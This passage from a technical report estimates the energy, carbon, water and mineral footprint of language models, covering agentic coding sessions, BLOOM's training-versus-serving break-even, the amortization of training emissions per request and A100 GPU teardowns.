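An agent is a program that uses a model to work through a task in steps, such as reading files, running code and checking the result. Each step sends the model a new request containing the conversation so far. One instruction can lead to dozens of requests, all much longer than a chat question. To avoid reprocessing the same text, providers store and reuse its key-value cache, which is called prompt caching.

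Caching reduces the extra energy needed for long inputs but doesn't eliminate it. According to Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, the median prompt has about 1,000 tokens in ordinary use and 68,000 in agentic use. Based on their law, an agentic request without caching takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Caching removes 93% of the energy for prefill, but the request still takes 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one because the GPUs have to read the stored input for every output token.

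Coding agents log the tokens they use, so their users can estimate the electricity. Couch estimated that the median session with Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 24 requests, used 41 Wh. That is about 138 times the 0.3 Wh often quoted for a chat query. The law gives a similar result, since 24 requests at 4.8 times the ordinary energy equal 115 ordinary requests, though its ordinary request may differ from Couch's. Couch calls the estimate "napkin math". It starts from outside estimates for GPT-4o and assumes that each type of token uses energy in proportion to its price, so a cached token uses a tenth as much as a new one.

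Heavier users reach much higher figures. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), Zeke Hausfather counted 1,138 typed prompts over eight weeks, which led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens. Three methods of converting tokens into energy gave totals between 70 and 330 kWh, with a best estimate of 170 kWh. That estimate equals about 150 Wh per typed prompt, or 12 Wh per request.

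The most detailed log comes from Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*. One engineer's work with Claude Code over ten weeks used 993 million tokens, of which 94.8% were read from the cache and less than 0.4% were output. From this log, they estimated 10 kWh with EcoLogits, an open-source calculator that bases the GPUs' energy on output tokens alone, and 248 kWh with their own method, which also counts the energy for reading the cache.

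| Log and method | Tokens, millions | Estimate, kWh | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, EcoLogits | 993 | 10 | 10 |
| The Climate Brink, best estimate | 3,200 | 170 | 53 |
| Couch, median session | 0.59 | 0.041 | 69 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, own method | 993 | 248 | 250 |

All four rows describe the same product. Each takes its token count from logs and its energy from a modelled estimate, so the 25-fold range mostly reflects disagreement about how much energy a token takes. The lowest figure is hard to defend for agents because it ignores input, which makes up nearly all their tokens. The highest is also doubtful. About 90% of it comes from reading the cache. Vartziotis and colleagues tested their method only on requests with 500 input tokens, while a typical request in the log has about 154,000. They place their results at or near the high end of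 the plausible range.

Applying Couch's energy per token to their log gives about 67 kWh. Like the other two figures, this is an estimate, but it suggests that the engineer's ten weeks took at least several tens of kilowatt-hours.

Batching may help agents less than it helps chat users, because the GPUs have to read each user's cache separately. In the estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues, reducing the batch from 64 requests to 4 raises the total by only 13%. Starting a new session for each task would save more, because the cache grows with the conversation. Doing so lowers their estimate from 248 to 97 kWh, although an agent that has lost useful information may need extra requests to recover it.

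Adding up the token counts in the logs can also give a total that is too high or too low. Claude Code writes the token count of each response several times, so counting every line would have inflated Hausfather's total by a factor of 2.2. When an agent passes work to a second agent, the main log records only the last request of that work. Vartziotis and colleagues found that this understated the tokens for delegated work tenfold. Correcting it raised their energy estimate by only about 5%, because the engineer's agent delegated little and mostly used a small model when it did.

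Researchers can measure energy directly when they run the models themselves. *AgentStop* (2026) does this for agents on consumer devices, where a failed coding task used 3.0 Wh and a failed web question 0.35 Wh. The coding model was small, and a task could involve 50 to 60 requests. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares direct questions with systems of one, two and four agents on software tasks, and finds that energy use generally increases with the number of agents. These results support the pattern in the logs, but they are a poor basis for estimating the energy use of the large models behind commercial services.

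Agents can also fail, and a user who repeats a failed task causes its emissions twice. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes dividing the energy used by the number of tasks that succeed. One model finished every task but got only 76% right, so its energy per finished task was about a quarter lower than its energy per successful task. A model that uses less energy per task can lose its advantage on this measure if it fails more often.

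### What a deployment measurement must state

None of the three main studies of serving reports everything a reader needs.

| | BLOOM trial | Google, Gemini | Jegham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean energy per request | Yes | No, median | Yes, for fixed lengths |
| Input and output tokens | No | No | Yes |
| Hardware | 16 A100s | Not specified | Inferred |
| Traffic | 558 requests an hour | No | No |
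| Batch size | 1 | No | Assumed to be 8 |
| Idle capacity | Its own machine only | Yes | No |
| Cooling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware manufacture | No | Yes | No |
| Carbon intensity, g/kWh | 394 | 94 after clean-power purchases | 353 for OpenAI's models |

The most important numbers are the total electricity and the total number of requests over the same period, because they give the mean electricity per request, which others can multiply by their own usage. A median can accompany the mean. The period should cover at least a full week, since quiet nights and weekends raise the idle electricity per request, and a measurement taken only at busy times would miss this.

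A footprint report should list tokens in four groups: new input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache, and output, including reasoning that users don't see. A single total can mislead because a million cached tokens may take far less energy than a million output tokens. Reports on agents should also define "request", which can mean either a prompt the user typed or one call to the model. Hausfather's log had 12 calls for every typed prompt.

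The operator should then list the model, the type and number of chips, the average batch size, and the power the machines draw when the model is loaded but receiving no requests. Others can use this idle power to recalculate the result for different traffic, as in the formula for BLOOM. The operator should list reserve machines, cooling and hardware manufacture separately, so that readers can exclude them when comparing the result with one that covers less. The reported emissions should include the location-based figure.

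A provider already has most of these numbers, since it bills customers by the token and meters its data centres. But according to Llopis-Garcia, no major provider publishes its energy use per token as of autumn 2026. Google gives its figure per prompt, and Mistral gives one for a 400-token response but doesn't state the length of the input.

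## Comparing training with deployment

BLOOM would have had to serve users for more than six years at the traffic level of its 18-day trial to emit as much as its training did. A popular service could reach that point within days or weeks. After that, training accounts for less than half of the total emissions. The share of training emissions that should be assigned to each request depends on how many requests the model answers before its owner retires it.

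### BLOOM's break-even point

The break-even point is the number of requests at which serving a model has emitted as much as training it. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) defines the same point in terms of energy and calls it the inference crossover. With the trial's figure of about 1.6 grams per request, BLOOM's break-even point is

*50,500,000 g ÷ 1.56 g per request = 32.4 million requests*

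The trial machine received about 13,400 requests a day, and at that rate it would take 6.6 years to match the emissions from training. A service with 10 million requests a day and the same emissions per request would take just over three days.

This calculation holds the model, hardware, grid and emissions per request constant. Constant emissions per request is the weakest assumption, because about three quarters of the machine's electricity went into keeping the model loaded. Even with no users, the machine would emit about 16 kg a day and reach 50.5 tonnes in 8.7 years, so the 6.6-year figure depends more on keeping the machine running than on how many requests it serves. For a busy service, a better starting point is the 0.95 Wh that each additional request used in the trial. That electricity emits 0.37 grams, which puts the break-even point at 135 million requests, or about two weeks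 at 10 million a day. Batching would lower the emissions per request and raise the break-even point further.

The two figures also differ in scope, because the 50.5 tonnes include hardware manufacture but the 1.56 grams include neither hardware nor cooling.

| Case | Grams per request | Break-even, million requests | Years at the trial's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 1.56 | 32 | 6.6 |
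| Training at 43.4 tonnes, from measured power | 1.56 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Serving with cooling and hardware | 2.0 | 25 | 5.2 |
| Serving with cooling and hardware, in France | 0.55 | 92 | 19 |
| Whole BigScience project, published total of 123.8 tonnes | 1.56 | 79 | 16 |

The grid has the largest effect on the break-even point. Luccioni and colleagues trained BLOOM on electricity that emitted 57 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour and served it on electricity that emitted 394, so deployment emissions match training emissions sooner. Measured in electricity alone, the break-even point is 174 million requests (690 MWh ÷ 3.96 Wh), which the trial machine would need 36 years to serve. Anyone who quotes a break-even point should therefore state whether it refers to energy or emissions.

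In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) calculated how many requests it takes to use as much electricity as training and fine-tuning did for four smaller relatives of BLOOM, called BLOOMz. This break-even point rose with model size, from 205 million requests for the model with 560 million parameters to 593 million for the one with 7 billion. The full BLOOM's 433 MWh of dynamic electricity equals 456 million requests at 0.95 Wh each, which is within the BLOOMz range. This figure leaves out the electricity BLOOM used while waiting for requests, because the BLOOMz tests sent requests one after another and involved little waiting. With waiting included, the break-even point falls to 109 million of the trial's requests. The comparison is rough, because the BLOOMz answers averaged at most 13 tokens and nobody has published the length of BLOOM's.

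### Why older estimates disagree

The BLOOM study cites earlier figures that put inference at 80–90% of Nvidia's machine learning workload and about one third of Meta's machine learning footprint. Workload and footprint are different measures, so the figures don't contradict each other, and neither describes the lifetime of a single model.

The Nvidia figure started as an estimate of cost. AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019) covered an Nvidia conference at which the company was promoting an inference chip. It reported that inference took an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the cost of machine learning at scale, but did not explain how the estimate was made. Patterson and colleagues cited the article for a share of "the ML workload", and the BLOOM study described it as a share of Nvidia's own workload. *Power Hungry Processing* attributes the same range to Amazon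 Web Services (AWS), as a share of demand for machine learning in the cloud. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) gives 80–90% as a share of all AI computing power.

The Meta figure comes from *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022), which reports several shares. The "one third" probably refers to RM1, one of Meta's recommendation models, because the BLOOM study attributes the remainder to data and training. Data processing took 31% of RM1's energy, experiments and training 29%, and inference 40%.

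| Source | Inference's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| AIwire | 80–90% | Cost of machine learning at scale |
| Wu and colleagues, all of Meta | 70% | Power capacity of AI infrastructure |
| Wu and colleagues, Meta's language model | 65% | Operational footprint of training and inference |
| Wu and colleagues, RM1 | 40% | Energy, including data processing |
| Patterson and colleagues (2022), Google | 60% | Energy for all machine learning |

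The Google figure is the best measured. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) measured the company's machine learning electricity use for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and found roughly the same split between training and deployment each time. Their total includes research and development.

Inference's share of power capacity can differ from its share of energy, because a company has to size its inference machines for the busiest hours. A company-wide share for one week compares the energy used to serve existing models with the energy used to train future ones. If the company is quickly expanding its training, inference's share of that week's energy can be modest even though each model will eventually use most of its energy in service. For Meta's 65% figure, Wu and colleagues counted inference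 only over the period of offline training, so a longer time in service would raise the share.

All of these figures also predate the mass use of chatbots. Newkirk and colleagues cite a later estimate for a hypothetical language model that receives as many requests as a search engine. Its inference would use 1,386 times the energy of training GPT-3, or 99.9% of the total for training and inference. An account of one model therefore needs that model's own request count rather than an industry percentage.

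### Charging training to each request

Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (July 2026), treat training the way an LCA treats the manufacture of a server, as a one-time emission to spread over later use. All eight authors work for Amazon or its cloud business AWS, which sells computing for both training and serving and so has an interest in how companies divide these emissions. Their formulas are simple enough for anyone to check:

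*a = T ÷ N*

*f = T ÷ (T + N × c)*

T is the total emissions from training, N is the number of requests the model answers in its lifetime, and c is the operational emissions of one request. a is the training emissions per request, and f is training's share of training and operational emissions combined. At the break-even point, lifetime operational emissions (N × c) equal T, so f is 50%.

If BLOOM had stayed in service for 25 months at the trial's traffic, it would have answered 10.2 million requests. Training would then account for 5 grams of emissions per request and serving for 1.56 grams, so training's share would be 76%.

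Bashir and colleagues apply the formula to a leading model that takes about 45,000 MWh to train. Their narrow boundary covers only the final training run, and their wide boundary adds research and hardware. The last column is calculated from the same inputs.

| Requests a day | Training's share, narrow boundary | Training's share, wide boundary | Time to break even, narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
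| 10 million | 94% | 99% | 35 years |
| 100 million | 63% | 89% | 3.5 years |
| 2.5 billion | 6% | 25% | 51 days |
| 10 billion | 2% | 8% | 13 days |

The paper doesn't state the lifetime or the energy per request behind this table, but a reader can work them out. All eight shares fit a lifetime of 25 months (about 760 days), 0.35 Wh per request, and a wide boundary that is five times the narrow one. For 100 million requests a day and the narrow boundary:

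*100 million × 760 days × 0.35 Wh = 26,600 MWh*

*45,000 ÷ (45,000 + 26,600) = 63%*

The shares determine only the product of lifetime and energy per request, so a lifetime of 13 months at about 0.67 Wh per request would fit equally well. The longer lifetime, at 0.35 Wh, is more likely because the paper lists the same lifetime for GPT-4 and Sam Altman gave a similar figure, 0.34 Wh, for ChatGPT.

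The calculation compares energy use, so it gives the right share of emissions only if training and serving use equally carbon-intensive electricity. With the grids used for BLOOM, which emitted 57 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour for training and 394 for serving, training's share would fall from 63% to 20%.

The factor of five for the wide boundary is probably too high. Bashir and colleagues derive it from BLOOM, whose emissions rise from 24.7 tonnes for the GPUs' electricity to 123.8 tonnes for the whole project. But the boundary they recommend for immediate reporting already includes idle power and hardware, which bring BLOOM's emissions to 50.5 tonnes. The whole-project total is only 2.45 times that. Using 2.45 instead of five would lower training's share under the wide boundary from 25% to 14% at 2.5 billion requests a day. The wide boundary also includes the hardware used for training,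 while c excludes the hardware used for serving, which further raises training's share.

The boundary matters less as traffic grows. A fivefold increase in T raises total emissions per request almost fivefold at 10 million requests a day, but by about a quarter at 2.5 billion. A company with a little-used model should therefore focus on the training figure, while one with a very popular model should measure its serving emissions first.

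Training emissions, like those from making an existing server, have already occurred, so skipping a request saves at most c, the emissions from serving it. The training charge, which is each request's share of training emissions, also falls as use grows, so a model's emissions per request can fall while its total emissions rise. A report should therefore list the training charge and the serving emissions separately.

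### Requests, tokens or device-seconds

Dividing the footprint by the number of requests assigns a one-word classification the same share as a long conversation. According to Bashir and colleagues, the computing needed per request varies by a factor of 6 within one model and by a factor of more than 25 across types of task. They compare requests with two main alternatives, tokens and device-seconds (the time a request occupies a processor).

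Suppose we divide 12 grams of training emissions between two requests. The first produces 100 tokens and takes 1 device-second. The second produces 300 tokens about a very long document and takes 11 device-seconds.

| Unit | Short request, grams | Long request, grams |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 6 | 6 |
| Output token | 3 | 9 |
| Device-second | 1 | 11 |

Device-seconds track resource use most closely and also work for images and speech, but they are harder to forecast. Forecasting requests requires only the volume, forecasting tokens also requires the average length, and forecasting device-seconds requires the mix of easy and hard requests. Device-seconds are also hard for users to interpret and, like GPU-hours, are a poor basis for comparing companies with different hardware.

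Bashir and colleagues recommend tokens as the unit for services that handle only text, because providers already count them for billing, and device-seconds for services that mix text with other media. They also want companies to report a second unit. They reject revenue and business value as units for public reports, because a model's reported footprint would then depend on how profitably its owner used it.

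They also calculate that two defensible reports on the same model could differ by more than two orders of magnitude in the training emissions they assign to a single request. The boundary contributes a factor of 5, the unit a factor of 6 to 25 and the lifetime a factor of 2, which multiply to 60 to 250. This range applies to individual requests, because in the example changing the unit moves emissions from one request to the other but leaves the average at 6 grams. For the average request, the boundary and the lifetime account for a factor of about 10, before counting differences in traffic.

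### Forecasting a model's lifetime

A server lasts until it wears out or its owner replaces it on a schedule, but a model goes out of use when a better one appears. Bashir and colleagues list lifetimes of about 13 months for Claude 2, 14 for Llama 2, 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 for GPT-4. Their range of 13 to 25 months rests on these four models, all released in 2023. They count some lifetimes as ending when a successor comes out, but people can keep running an open model they have downloaded, so it is unclear what a lifetime means for open models.

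The number of requests is even harder to predict. Kron (2026), in *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, divides an estimated 10,000 tonnes for training GPT-4 by 1.4 trillion queries. This gives 7 milligrams per query, although the printed result is a thousand times smaller because of a mix-up between kilograms and grams. Kron estimated the number of queries from ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from about 60 million to 530 million while GPT-4 was its main model. Interpolating between those user numbers gives only about 545 billion queries, or 18 milligrams each. Even at 18 milligrams, training adds just 4% to Kron's 0.44 grams for a simple query.

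Growth like this also affects the table by Bashir and colleagues. OpenAI reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in July 2025, after it had retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT. At that rate, 25 months of traffic would total 1.9 trillion requests, and training's share would be 6%. With 545 billion requests, the share is 19%. Applying a service's latest daily traffic to a model's whole lifetime can therefore make training look much less important than it was.

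Nobody can know in advance how many requests a model will answer, so Bashir and colleagues propose assigning each request a provisional share of the training emissions. The developer starts with a cautious forecast of total requests, updates it every quarter or year, and applies the new rate to later requests. When the model is retired, the developer calculates the final rate by dividing the training emissions by the number of requests the model answered.

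Suppose training a model emitted 10,000 tonnes, and its developer expects it to serve a trillion requests and so assigns 10 milligrams to each. If the model retires after 400 billion requests, the developer has assigned only 4,000 tonnes. The reconciliation spreads the other 6,000 over the same requests, which raises the figure to 25 milligrams per request. Without this step, optimistic forecasts would leave some emissions uncounted. Customers who have already published reports with the lower figure would have to correct them, which they may be reluctant to do for such small amounts.

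Developers also keep training models after release. They can treat each update as a new model with its own rate, which is simple but makes the reported figure jump. They can also add the update's emissions to those not yet assigned and recalculate the rate, which is smoother but requires a running total. No standard prescribes either method, so a developer should choose one and use it consistently.

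### When many companies deploy one model

A company that downloads an open model and serves it to customers benefits from training that someone else did. If every such company reports the full training emissions, the same tonnes are counted many times. For example, Meta reports about 2,290 tonnes for two of its Llama 3 models, so a thousand companies that each reported this amount would together claim 2.29 million tonnes. If neither Meta nor any of these companies reports the emissions, they are not counted at all.

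ISO 14044, the companion standard to ISO 14040, has three procedures for dividing a shared process, but Bashir and colleagues find that none of them fits. Dividing by physical use requires knowing each company's share of all requests, which nobody can observe for an open model. Dividing by revenue requires figures that companies keep private. Expanding the system to include all the products built on the model doesn't work either, because those products don't replace one another.

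They list three candidate rules, none of which the industry has adopted:

- Only the developer reports training, and other companies report their own fine-tuning and serving. This counts every tonne once, but leaves training out of the figures that most customers see.
- The developer publishes a charge per download or per request. Downloads are a poor measure of use. People had downloaded the largest BLOOMz model in *Power Hungry Processing* 606,096 times by November 2023, so each download would carry about 98 Wh of training energy, whether its owner ran the model once or a billion times.
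- Each company declares a fraction and explains its method. Nothing ensures that the fractions add up to one.

Under the developer-only rule, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models would report none of the emissions from training them. Amazon could therefore gain from this rule, though Bashir and colleagues don't favour any of the three rules. As a workable compromise, the developer could report the full amount, and other companies could show an inherited share separately from their own totals. This resembles supply chains in which a manufacturer publishes a product's footprint and buyers use it in their own accounts.

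When other people build new models from an open model, the additional training also emits carbon but often goes unreported. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* that every model page list the model's hardware, training time, carbon intensity and parent models. Knowing the parent models, a reader could add up the emissions of a whole family of models and count the original training only once.

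Their estimate of how much these derivatives add is much weaker. They cite 146 documented derivatives of Llama 3, at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each, and put the total at 0.5 to 3 times the original training's 7.7 million GPU-hours. But even at 500 GPU-hours each, 146 derivatives would use only 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original. Reaching the low end of their range would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be enough undocumented derivatives to reach that number, but they cite no figures that show this.

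## Counting water, metals and waste

The BLOOM study counted only greenhouse gases, which is common. *From Cradle to Cloud* found that AI studies report water, materials and toxicity far less consistently than energy and carbon. A carbon total is a poor substitute for these measures, because a part responsible for little of the carbon can cause much of another harm. In Nvidia's A100, the copper heat sink accounts for 4% of the carbon from manufacturing but 91% of the cancer-related toxicity.

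Some environmental impacts rise and fall together. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a data centre's electricity use causes both carbon emissions and water consumption, and that hardware with embodied carbon later becomes electronic waste.

### Water at the data centre and the power station

Withdrawal is the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Jean Zay withdraws 3,000 cubic metres (m³) of mains water a year, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. Half of this evaporates during cooling, and the rest goes into the sewer.

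Water usage effectiveness is on-site water consumption divided by electricity use. For Jean Zay, this is 1.5 million litres ÷ 21.9 million kWh, or 0.07 litres per kWh. A survey of French data centres found 0.25 to 0.30 litres per kWh.

The assessment attributes 76 m³ of on-site consumption to Lucie's training, which is probably about twice the true amount. Lucie used 5% of the GPU-hours on the H100 partition, but Léobet and colleagues multiplied that 5% by the water consumption of the whole site. The partition uses only 10,299 of the site's 21,864 MWh of electricity. Dividing the water in proportion to electricity gives

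*1,500 m³ × (10,299 ÷ 21,864) × 5.04% = 36 m³.*

Leaving cooling and power conditioning out of the electricity figures would raise this to 40 m³. The published 76 m³ would be correct only if the H100 partition caused all of the site's evaporation. The partition's share of evaporation could be higher than its share of electricity, because its cooling loop is one of the main uses of water, but the assessment includes no separate meter reading.

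Power stations also consume water, mainly by evaporating it to cool their steam. The French power company EDF reports 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour for 2024. Lucie's training used about 520 MWh, so this adds 447 m³, more than twelve times the on-site amount, and brings the total to about 480 m³. Léobet and colleagues mention EDF's figure but leave this water out of their result. The total is six times their published number, although correcting the on-site figure alone would halve that number.

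Off-site water also matters when an operator chooses a cooling system. Replacing evaporative cooling with electric chillers lowers on-site water consumption, but the chillers use more electricity, and generating it consumes water at power stations.

Using a litre of water does more harm where water is scarce. Some assessments therefore weight water use by local scarcity and report it in "world-equivalent" cubic metres, as Lees-Perasso and colleagues do in their report for ADEME. They give 185 m³ for the French electricity that one A100 uses in three years of training, or 17.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. This is twenty times EDF's unweighted figure for France, so adding or comparing weighted and unweighted litres would be misleading.

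### Taking an A100 apart

*More than Carbon* (2025), by Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues including Luccioni, is the most detailed study of harms other than carbon. It covers the 40 GB A100 and is the teardown behind the ADEME report. Cloud companies supplied broken GPUs for the teardown.

The researchers separated a card into its casing, heat sink, circuit board, power modules and main chip package, which holds the GPU and its memory. They weighed and measured the parts. They dissolved the packaging of the power modules and other large components in hot sulphuric acid to reach the silicon inside.

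A second analysis identified the chemical elements. The researchers ground up the parts, heated them to 500 °C to remove the plastic, and dissolved the powder in several mixtures of acids. They then used a plasma to make the atoms in each solution emit light, whose wavelengths and brightness show which elements are present and in what amounts. They did not analyse the casing this way, because most of it would have burned off.

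These measurements replaced generic values for metals in a life cycle database. The researchers also added an allowance for metal lost during production, assuming smaller losses for more expensive metals. The measurements did not cover how much energy, water or chemicals the factories used, so those figures still come from databases. No suitable manufacturing data existed for the power modules, and the result is probably too low.

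### Sixteen kinds of impact

The study uses the 16 impact categories of the European Union's Product Environmental Footprint method. Besides climate change, they include fine particles, ionising radiation, toxicity to people and freshwater life, water use, and the depletion of fossil fuels and minerals. Three categories cover eutrophication, an excess of nutrients in freshwater, the sea or soil.

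The method expresses mineral depletion in kilograms of antimony equivalent. Morand and colleagues explain that this unit weights the amount of each metal by its rarity relative to antimony, so a gram of gold counts for far more than a gram of copper. Making one A100 depletes minerals by 6.05 grams of antimony equivalent. The heat sink, which is 98% copper by weight, accounts for 80% of this, and the circuit board, with its gold contacts, accounts for 14%. The main chip package causes 82% of the manufacturing carbon but very little of the mineral depletion.

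Falk and colleagues then calculated the impacts of training BLOOM in France and OpenAI's GPT-4 in Iowa. They assumed that each GPU runs continuously at 400 watts for three years. BLOOM's GPU-hours come from its developers, while the 57 million for GPT-4 come from unofficial estimates. The next table gives the stage with the largest share of each impact. BLOOM's shares for freshwater eutrophication and water are calculated from the ADEME report.

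| Impact | BLOOM, France | GPT-4, Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Use, 87% | Use, 97% |
| Fossil resources | Use, 98% | Use, 96% |
| Water, weighted by scarcity | Use, about 75% | Use, 86% |
| Freshwater eutrophication | Use, about 91% | Manufacture, 81% |
| Minerals and metals | Manufacture, 85% | Manufacture, 71% |
| Human toxicity, cancer | Manufacture, almost 100% | Manufacture, 94% |

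The use phase accounts for the largest share of the impact in 11 of the 16 categories for BLOOM and in 10 for GPT-4. Both models ran on the same type of GPU, so the differences come mainly from the electricity. In the database, French power causes much more freshwater eutrophication per kilowatt-hour than American power. Because French power is mostly nuclear, it also causes almost all of the ionising radiation from BLOOM's training.

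The abstract of the study's first version attributed 96% of BLOOM's climate impact to use. The paper's figures give 87%, since Falk and colleagues calculate 38.9 tonnes of CO2e for the GPUs' electricity and 5.8 tonnes for the GPUs themselves. Both amounts are higher than in the BLOOM study, which assumed cleaner electricity and a longer hardware life.

Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of a GPU's footprint when the card is used for inference. Lees-Perasso and colleagues used power readings from BLOOM's deployment trial to assume that a GPU serving users draws 125 watts. At that power, manufacturing accounts for 25% of the card's climate impact over three years, instead of 10%, and for just over half of its scarcity-weighted water use.

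### Comparing unlike harms

To compare impacts measured in different units, such as kilograms of antimony and cases of disease, Falk and colleagues divided each result by a yearly budget per person, based on estimates of how much damage the planet can absorb. Training GPT-4 used up the yearly climate budgets of 11,522 people, the fine-particle budgets of 2,884 and the mineral budgets of 678. BLOOM used up the fossil-resource budgets of nearly 200 people, the fine-particle budgets of almost 100 and the climate budgets of 53. BLOOM's fossil-resource figure is so high because the model was trained largely on nuclear power, and uranium counts as a fossil resource here.

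The paper also states that BLOOM exceeds the budgets of 100 people in 11 of the 15 categories that have a budget. That can't be right, because the paper also puts the second-highest category at just under 100 people's budgets. Recalculating with the ADEME report's figures gives 11 categories above the budget of one person.

Relative to these budgets, BLOOM's impact from fine particles is larger than its impact on the climate. The Lucie assessment, for a model trained on the same grid, treated particles and ionising radiation as marginal without calculating them. The budgets rest on debatable judgements about what the planet can absorb, so the comparison doesn't prove that particles matter more, but it is a good reason to calculate an impact before dismissing it.

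The toxicity results are the least certain. In the European method, the indicators for cancer and freshwater toxicity have the lowest reliability rating, while the climate indicator has the highest. Even for climate, switching databases changed the result for the A100's main chip package by around 50%.

The cancer indicator estimates additional cases of disease. Taken at face value, the ADEME report's figures imply about 0.0015 cases for BLOOM and 0.08 for GPT-4. Manufacture accounts for nearly 100% of the total, but the total is small, at least for a single model. The indicator doesn't show who bears the risk. Falk and colleagues argue that it falls mainly on people near mines and factories, many of whom have little access to AI services. *Expert Assessment* reports that copper mining, for example, can acidify water and contaminate soil with heavy metals and radioactive material.

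### Metals in other GPUs and servers

Morand and colleagues found that the mineral depletion from making an Nvidia workstation card stayed mostly constant from 2013 to 2024, while its carbon footprint grew. The depletion estimate stayed mostly constant largely because their formula assigns every card the same 6.05 grams of antimony equivalent, a value taken from the A100. The GPU die and the memory, which vary between cards, add less than 0.01 grams for an A100.

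Teardowns of other cards show large differences. Lees-Perasso and colleagues report 3.5 grams for the version of the A100 that fits an ordinary server slot, and 27 grams for the GH200, which combines a newer GPU with a CPU. Connectors account for 64% of the GH200's figure, which excludes its cooling system.

Other researchers have started to use these data. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) used ADEME's calculator to estimate how much making GPUs depletes minerals. Lacking better data, it assumed that the heat sink makes up 53% of every card's weight. Since copper can dominate the result, weighing the heat sink would be an easy way to improve such an estimate.

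*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, uses the composition of the A100 GPU to attribute metals to training runs. Including three existing base models adds 106 kg of copper, 3.5 kg of iron and 1.6 kg of tin, which raises the total roughly a hundredfold. These amounts are lower bounds because they include only the metal in finished GPUs, not losses in mining and production.

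A study of GPUs alone also misses the metals in the rest of the server. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that power supplies were among the largest contributors to resource depletion from the hardware used for the speech model Moshi. An ordinary rack server weighs about 16 kg, including 12 kg of iron and its alloys and almost 3 kg of other metals, according to *Expert Assessment*.

### Reuse, recycling and disposal

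According to Lees-Perasso and colleagues, disposing of an A100 emits 2.2 kg of CO2e, compared with 126 kg for making it. The card weighs only 1.5 kg, and dismantling and shredding it takes far less energy than making its chips. But disposal accounts for 33% of the card's toxicity to freshwater life when the card spends three years training models in France, and 42% when it serves users. Circuit boards contain arsenic, cadmium and lead, which can harm freshwater life even in small amounts.

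For GPT-4, Falk and colleagues report that disposal typically contributes less than 2% to each impact, partly because its impact is spread over the hardware's many hours of use. Manufacturing impacts are spread over the same hours, so this can't explain why disposal's share is small. Combining the paper's total for freshwater toxicity with the ADEME report's figure for disposal puts disposal's share of that impact at about 17%.

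These results are likely too low, because the database covers only legal waste treatment. Much of the world's electronic waste goes to illegal or informal sites, where workers may burn or dissolve equipment to recover metals. Falk and colleagues also had too little data to distinguish between French and American recycling, so they modelled both the same way. Their method gives no credit for recycled metal that replaces newly mined metal. They left out the database's water value for disposal because it was clearly wrong. The ADEME report also leaves out the work of preparing equipment for reuse.

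Owners handle old accelerators differently. People in the industry told Lees-Perasso and colleagues that GPUs used for AI last two to four years. IDRIS keeps its older GPUs for lighter work and has reconditioned storage so that it lasts about 50% longer. Reuse postpones disposal and can replace the purchase of a new machine. Longer use matters most for impacts that come mainly from manufacture, such as cancer-related toxicity, which would roughly triple per GPU-hour if a GPU lasted one year instead of three.

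### Estimates for BLOOM's missing entries

The later data allow rough estimates of some of what the BLOOM study left out. The estimates are based on the 564 MWh calculated from measured power and the 24.2 GPU lifetimes that the run used up at IDRIS's replacement and use rates.

| Entry | Rough estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Water consumed at Jean Zay | 39 m³ | 0.07 litres per kWh |
| Water consumed at power stations | 485 m³ | 0.86 litres per kWh |
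| Mineral depletion from making the GPUs | 0.15 kg of antimony equivalent | 6.05 grams per GPU |
| Weight of discarded GPUs | 37 kg | 1.5 kg per GPU |

Both water rates date from after BLOOM's training, and the site's rate may have changed when IDRIS installed the liquid-cooled H100 partition in 2024. The GPU figures are for the 40 GB card, but BLOOM used the 80 GB version.

The servers' metal content is harder to estimate, because the server that Luccioni and colleagues used as a stand-in had a carbon figure but no list of metals. We also don't know how many litres of water the chip factories consumed, since the A100 study reports water only in scarcity-weighted units. The harm from disposal will depend on whether the old A100s go to another user, a licensed recycler or an informal scrapyard.

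## Checking a published figure and estimating an undisclosed one

Most readers of a published carbon footprint can't see the meter readings or job logs behind it, but they can check whether its numbers are consistent and work out how much a missing number could change the total. If a developer publishes no footprint, an outsider can estimate one from the hardware and the amount of computing, but a wrong guess about one input can make the estimate several times too high.

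### Six checks

1. List the activities and equipment that the figure covers. "Training" can mean the final run or the whole project, and some totals also include use.
2. Multiply GPU-hours by the chip's rated power and compare the result with the reported electricity, which should be roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as high for a complete system.
3. Look for idle electricity, including reserve machines and, for a service, the power that keeps the model loaded.
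4. Find the lifetime and use rate assumed for the hardware, then recalculate with three years and with six.
5. Divide the emissions from electricity by the kilowatt-hours. The result should match the grid where the machines ran, unless the operator has subtracted purchases of clean power.
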